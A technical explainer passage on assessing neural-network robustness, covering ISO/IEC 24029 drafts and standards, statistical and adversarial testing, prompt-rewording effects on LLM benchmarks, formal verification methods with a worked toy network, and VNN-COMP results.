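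The December 2025 draft of Part 3 turns this description of statistical testing into requirements. As far as the public catalogues show, it hasn't been published as a standard yet, so details may change. ISO/IEC recorded the close of voting on 28 April 2026, and in September the StandICT catalogue still listed ISO/IEC's *AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* as a draft.

The largest addition is a set of duties for each stage of a system's life, where the 2021 workflow describes a single assessment.

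| Stage | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Inception | Required: document the robustness objectives and metrics, and justify any thresholds set |
| Design and development | Required: describe the data, and set thresholds for any new risks |
| Verification and validation | Required: test each part of the domain against its threshold, and test meaningful combinations of disturbances |
| Deployment | Recommended: check that new hardware or less precise arithmetic does not breach the thresholds |
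| Operation and monitoring | Required: regularly collect data from actual use and test against the same thresholds |
| Continuous validation, for networks that keep learning | Required: test on both the new and the earlier data |
| Re-evaluation | Required: repeat the original assessment and document what has changed |
| Retirement | Recommended: make a final assessment, which can help the designers of a replacement |

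Following the rule on combinations could require a lot of data. Fog at night may cause failures that neither fog nor darkness causes alone, but five disturbances can form 26 combinations of two or more, and each combination needs its own data. The rule refers to "meaningful" combinations, so the evaluator has to decide which ones to test.

The ISO/IEC draft also distinguishes between in-domain and out-of-distribution robustness. Its example is a speech recogniser designed for the German of Germany. Background noise and rare loanwords are unusual conditions within its domain, so they test in-domain robustness. Austrian German is outside the domain. Testing the recogniser on Austrian German doesn't mean that it is suitable for Austrians, but users can learn what to expect if they try using it there.

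A change in the proportions of different groups can also count as out-of-distribution. Suppose the recogniser gets 96% of men's sentences right and 90% of women's. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 93%. If 80% of its users are women, this falls to 91.2%, although its accuracy for each group is unchanged. An evaluator who reports accuracy separately for each group will see the cause.

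Under the draft, a system counts as robust if the "measured performance drop" is below the threshold chosen in advance. Read literally, this rule would pass the road-sign network based on 1,000 clear and 1,000 foggy images, even though its true drop could well exceed 5 points. Replacing the measured drop with its upper confidence bound would fix this and give companies a reason to collect enough data.

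The draft also suggests measuring the entropy of a network's predictions, which is low when the network is confident, and treating low entropy as a sign of robustness. This needs care, because the network that misread most of the altered digits in the 2014 experiments was highly confident in its wrong answers and would have looked very robust by this measure. ISO/IEC are more cautious about two other techniques, which they recommend only for comparing networks. One estimates the smallest change that alters a decision, and the other estimates the curvature of a network's outputs.

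A short clause at the end covers adversarial robustness. The evaluator sets a maximum change, alters the test inputs within that limit, and reports the share that the network misclassifies. The draft names the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent for finding these changes. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps in the direction that raises the error, recalculating the direction each time and staying within the limit, so it usually finds more failures than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step.

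ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 does not specify in this clause how large the change should be, how to measure its size, or how many steps the attack should take. A supplier could choose the weaker method and report a lower error rate for the same network. To make error rates comparable, an evaluator would have to report all these settings and use the strongest attack available.

### Rewording a prompt

The contrastive measure can also be tried on large language models, which the 2021 report does not discuss, most obviously by rewording the questions they are asked. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions in six common benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. The models' scores fell significantly, but their ranking stayed relatively stable. The original benchmarks are therefore still mostly adequate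 for choosing between the models, but they could mislead someone who needs a minimum level of accuracy.

The scoring method may cause part of such a drop. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the variation in scores between prompts to rigid scoring methods, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of unexpected phrasing. When they used a language model to judge the answers instead, the scores varied much less. An evaluator should therefore check that the scoring method is robust to rewording before attributing the drop to the model being tested.

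Choosing a baseline is also harder than with road signs. Clear weather is a natural baseline for a camera, but a question has no normal wording. If a model scores between 70% and 80% depending on the wording, an evaluator can report a 10-point drop or a 10-point gain by choosing which wording to start from. A benchmark's original wording is a doubtful baseline too, because the model may have seen it in training, and a drop would then partly reflect memorised answers. It is fairer to draw many wordings from what real users type and report both the average and the worst score.

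## Formal methods: proving that the output stays stable

The tests described so far don't guarantee how a network behaves between the tested inputs. The developers of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of collisions, had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues pointed out in *Reluplex* (2017) that testing on this scale could not rule out faults in the neural networks proposed for the drone version, whose inputs (distances, angles and speeds) vary continuously.

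With a formal method, the evaluator chooses a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that f(X) ⊆ S, meaning that the network f gives an acceptable output for every input in X. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) states the problem in this form. If the proof succeeds, no adversary can find an input in X that produces an unacceptable output.

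### Two goals

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 lists two goals for formal methods, interpolation stability and maximum stable space. The formulas below are the standard ones from the research literature.

Interpolation stability applies to networks that return a quantity. It means that a bounded change in the input causes only a bounded change in the output:

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. For a network that estimates the distance to the car in front, the goal might be that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 never moves the estimate by more than half a metre.

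Maximum stable space applies to classifiers. It asks how far an input x\* can change in any direction before the network's decision changes. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call this distance the pointwise robustness:

ρ(f, x\*) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : some x with ‖x − x\*‖∞ ≤ ε has f(x) ≠ f(x\*)}

The symbol "inf" means the greatest lower bound, so ρ is the size at which failures begin. Neither formula includes the correct answer, so both concern stability rather than performance.

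### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two inner elements. ReLU is the common non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

The network classifies an input as class A if y is positive. For the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 1, so the class is A. The question is whether the class stays the same when each coordinate may move by up to e.

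The simplest approach is to track the range of each quantity separately. Since x₁ + x₂ can fall by at most 2e, h₁ is at least 1.5 − 2e. Since x₁ − x₂ can rise by at most 2e, h₂ is at most 0.5 + 2e. So y is at least 1 − 4e, which proves that the answer is stable for any e below 0.25.

The exact limit is twice as large. The interval calculation combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but no single input produces both, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is low and h₂ is highest when x₁ is high. The true minimum of y is 1 − 2e, which occurs when both coordinates are at their lowest, so the answer is stable for any e below 0.5.

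At e = 0.3 the interval bound is −0.2, although the true minimum is 0.4. The analysis is inconclusive because it has neither found a failure nor excluded one. At e = 0.6 the bound is also negative, but here the network does fail, since y is −0.2 at (1, −0.1). An evaluator should therefore count inconclusive results separately from passes and failures.

A method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval analysis is sound but incomplete. Random testing can miss counterexamples. If e is 0.51, the network fails on about 1% of the permitted inputs, and 100 random tests have a 37% chance of finding no failures.

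The number 0.5 also understates how stable the network is in some directions. The network outputs class A whenever x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both positive, so x₁ could increase indefinitely without changing the class. The formula for ρ measures only the largest square that fits around the input, and a different shape could cover far more of the region where the class stays the same.

### Four techniques

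The committee pairs uncertainty analysis with interpolation stability, and the other three techniques (solvers, optimization and abstract interpretation) with maximum stable space. The bibliography reprinted in GOST R lists three works on sensitivity and uncertainty analysis, dated 1992 to 2007, just before those on solvers.

Uncertainty analysis usually multiplies the uncertainty in each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, then adds the results. Near (1, 0.5) the example network computes y = 2x₂, so the derivatives are 0 and 2, and an uncertainty of e in each input gives 2e in the output. This calculation alone predicts the output's uncertainty but doesn't prove it, because the derivatives can change as the input moves. For instance, once x₁ drops below x₂, y becomes x₁ + x₂ and starts to depend on x₁.

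A proof needs a bound on the derivatives over the whole domain. In this network, their absolute values never add up to more than 2, so two inputs that differ by at most δ in each coordinate have outputs that differ by at most 2δ. That proves interpolation stability everywhere. It also gives the exact limit for the classification, since y starts at 1 and can't reach zero until δ is 0.5. In deep networks, simple bounds like this are often too loose to be useful.

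Solvers split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning zero. Once the solver fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear and a standard algorithm can find its minimum output. In the example at e = 0.3, h₁ is always active, so only h₂ needs splitting. If h₂ is active, y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. Since y is positive in both cases, the answer is stable.

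With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 of them. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every network. Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the splits. It temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output while it searches for a solution, fixes them one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only after fixing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

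They tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB and could replace a table of more than 2 GB. The researchers checked ten properties, such as that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 found a counterexample and 5 timed out. The 41 proofs for the first of the ten properties took an average of 2.7 hours each.

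Some of the counterexamples were not faults. Reluplex disproved a property about distant aircraft on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. In those cases the property itself was wrong, which no solver can detect. The other counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

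Katz and colleagues also found lower and upper bounds on the maximum stable space for one input. They proved that no change of up to 0.025 altered the advice, and they found a change within 0.05 that did. Checking values in between would narrow the gap. Proving interpolation stability for all inputs was much harder because the solver has to compare two copies of the network. They managed it only for small networks.

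Optimization methods search for the nearest failure directly. Finding it exactly is intractable for large networks, so Bastani and colleagues search only the region around the input in which every ReLU keeps its state. The network is linear there, so a linear program can find the nearest point in the region with a different label. In the example, that region is where y = 2x₂, and the nearest failure is at x₂ = 0, a distance of 0.5 from the input.

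The result is exact here only because the nearest failure lies in the same region as the input. In general, a closer failure may lie in a neighbouring region, so the method can overestimate the stable space. ISO/IEC's heading for this technique refers to proving a maximum stable space, but Bastani and colleagues' method only estimates it. An optimizer provides a proof if it searches every region or calculates a lower bound on y that holds across all of them.

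The estimate still helped expose weak tests. Bastani and colleagues retrained a network on adversarial examples from an older search method. The retrained network looked more robust when they tested it with the same method, but not when they used the linear program.

Abstract interpretation passes a whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Where the exact set becomes too complicated, the analysis replaces it with a simpler set that contains it. The method is sound because if every output in the larger set is acceptable, so is every output the network can produce from those inputs. The interval calculation above is the simplest version. According to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), the 2018 tool AI2 applied the idea to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and could represent sets as zonotopes.

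A zonotope is a symmetric shape with flat sides that records which quantities depend on the same inputs. At e = 0.3 in the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, and the straight line (1.1/1.2)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) is an upper limit for h₂. Because the analysis keeps h₁ in the form x₁ + x₂, it can subtract the limit for h₂ from h₁ before finding the minimum, which is 0.35.

| Method | Lower bound on y at e = 0.3 | Proves class A for e below |
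|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| Zonotopes | 0.35 | about 0.42 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.4 | 0.5 |

More precise shapes take more computation, and zonotopes can fail too. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives an example in which neither intervals nor a single zonotope can prove a property, but a pair of zonotopes can. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, which combines techniques. It uses zonotopes first and, if the result is inconclusive, passes the bounds to an exact solver, which makes the method complete.

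### From a clause to a standard

In August 2023, ISO/IEC published Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, which expands this clause into a 23-page International Standard. It describes four properties and, unlike the 2021 report, sets requirements.

| Property | What it expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same as inputs vary over a domain | A picture of a car keeps its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees |
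| Sensitivity | How much the output varies as inputs change | A numerical estimate stays within a set threshold |
| Relevance | The order of the inputs by their effect on the output | The wheels matter most in identifying a vehicle |
| Reachability | Whether a system controlled by the network can get into certain states | An aircraft that follows the network's advice never reaches a collision |

Maximum stable space remains as the open-ended form of stability, for which the standard's example is "what is the largest stable domain?" Interpolation stability is closest to sensitivity, which ISO/IEC consider especially suitable for networks that return a quantity. A note to the definition of sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when input changes are informative, which is very probably a mistake for "more likely".

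Relevance fits awkwardly among the formal properties because it requires human judgment. A tool could prove that the wheels have the greatest influence on the output, but people would still have to decide whether that ordering is acceptable. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 acknowledges that experts may disagree, and suggests a vote as one way to settle it.

Reachability is the most important addition for systems that act repeatedly. Katz and colleagues proved facts about single pieces of advice, but did not establish whether an aircraft that followed the advice over time would avoid a collision. A reachability proof addresses this, but it needs a model of how the aircraft and its surroundings behave, and it is only as reliable as that model.

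Under the standard, anyone who reports a stability result has to state the domain, the range of outputs and the property expected, so a supplier could not conform just by calling its network "provably stable". Anyone comparing two networks has to use the same task, domain and objective for both. But the standard does not set a minimum size for the domain, so a proof about input changes too small to matter could still meet these requirements.

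### Can the proofs scale?

ISO/IEC concede in Part 2 that formal methods can scale poorly. The best evidence on this comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose organisers have run rival tools on the same tasks every year since 2020. The main track had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A year later there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

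The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with case splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Nearly a third of the tasks involve tiny networks that classify sentences, and without those tasks it settled 91%. Its results on some of the benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Tasks settled |
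|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu task within the limit of 116 seconds per task, which shows how far the field has come since 2017. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 tasks allow only one pixel to change, while the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller, contain operations that are harder to bound. Current language models are transformers with billions of parameters, so these results do not suggest that anyone could prove much about a whole chatbot.

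All 36 settled traffic-sign tasks ended in counterexamples, so no tool proved any network stable around any of the pictures. Two of the three networks are more than 95% accurate on German signs.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that correctly classifies 83.5% of test pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For 66.0% of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the answer. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the two figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. The organisers selected 60 tasks from six such networks to cover a wide range of difficulty, and the winner settled 38.

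Each proof covers infinitely many altered versions of one picture, but the 66.0% is a statistical result because it comes from a sample of pictures. ISO/IEC describe this limitation of local properties in Part 2, explaining that a guarantee around one test picture does not extend to other pictures.

The tools can give wrong answers. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, although it settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks. The organisers could hardly have detected an error in those proofs, because the transformer benchmark's designers had already removed most tasks with counterexamples. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

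Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Katz and colleagues admitted that their safeguards against rounding did not guarantee soundness. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. Until then, an evaluator with a safety-critical network should confirm important results with a second, independent tool.

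Good tools are at least becoming quicker to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to create Vibecheck in two months. It took second place in 2026 and settled 3,108 tasks without a recorded error.

### Which changes does a proof cover?

Faster tools don't help if the evaluator proves stability against the wrong changes. Most image benchmarks let each pixel vary independently within a small range. This covers every adversarial change within that range, but fog or a turned camera alters many pixels by much more. A range wide enough to include fog would also include pictures of other things, for which the network should not give the same answer.

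One response is to describe the disturbance with a few numbers and prove stability over those. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit and feeds them to the classifier. Six tools settled all 72 tasks, proving stability in 64 and finding counterexamples in 8. The proofs cover only the slants that the generator can produce, so someone still has to test how well the generator imitates real handwriting.

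Another benchmark concerns a robot's camera moving indoors. The winner settled 99 of the 100 tasks, but the movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, are far smaller than the shaking of a real robot's camera.

The problem is easier when each input has a physical meaning. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken during flight. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. The company presents them as a realistic use case for future avionics, so they are not evidence from a system in service. Its engineers can state requirements in engineering terms, for example that the estimate must stay within an expected range when the sensor readings lie in given ranges.

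They also check that the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%, and that it stays stable when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 tasks, proving 45 properties and disproving 17. Each disproof gives the engineers a specific set of readings that breaks the requirement. They can decide whether such readings could occur in flight and, if so, retrain the network or restrict the conditions in which it operates.
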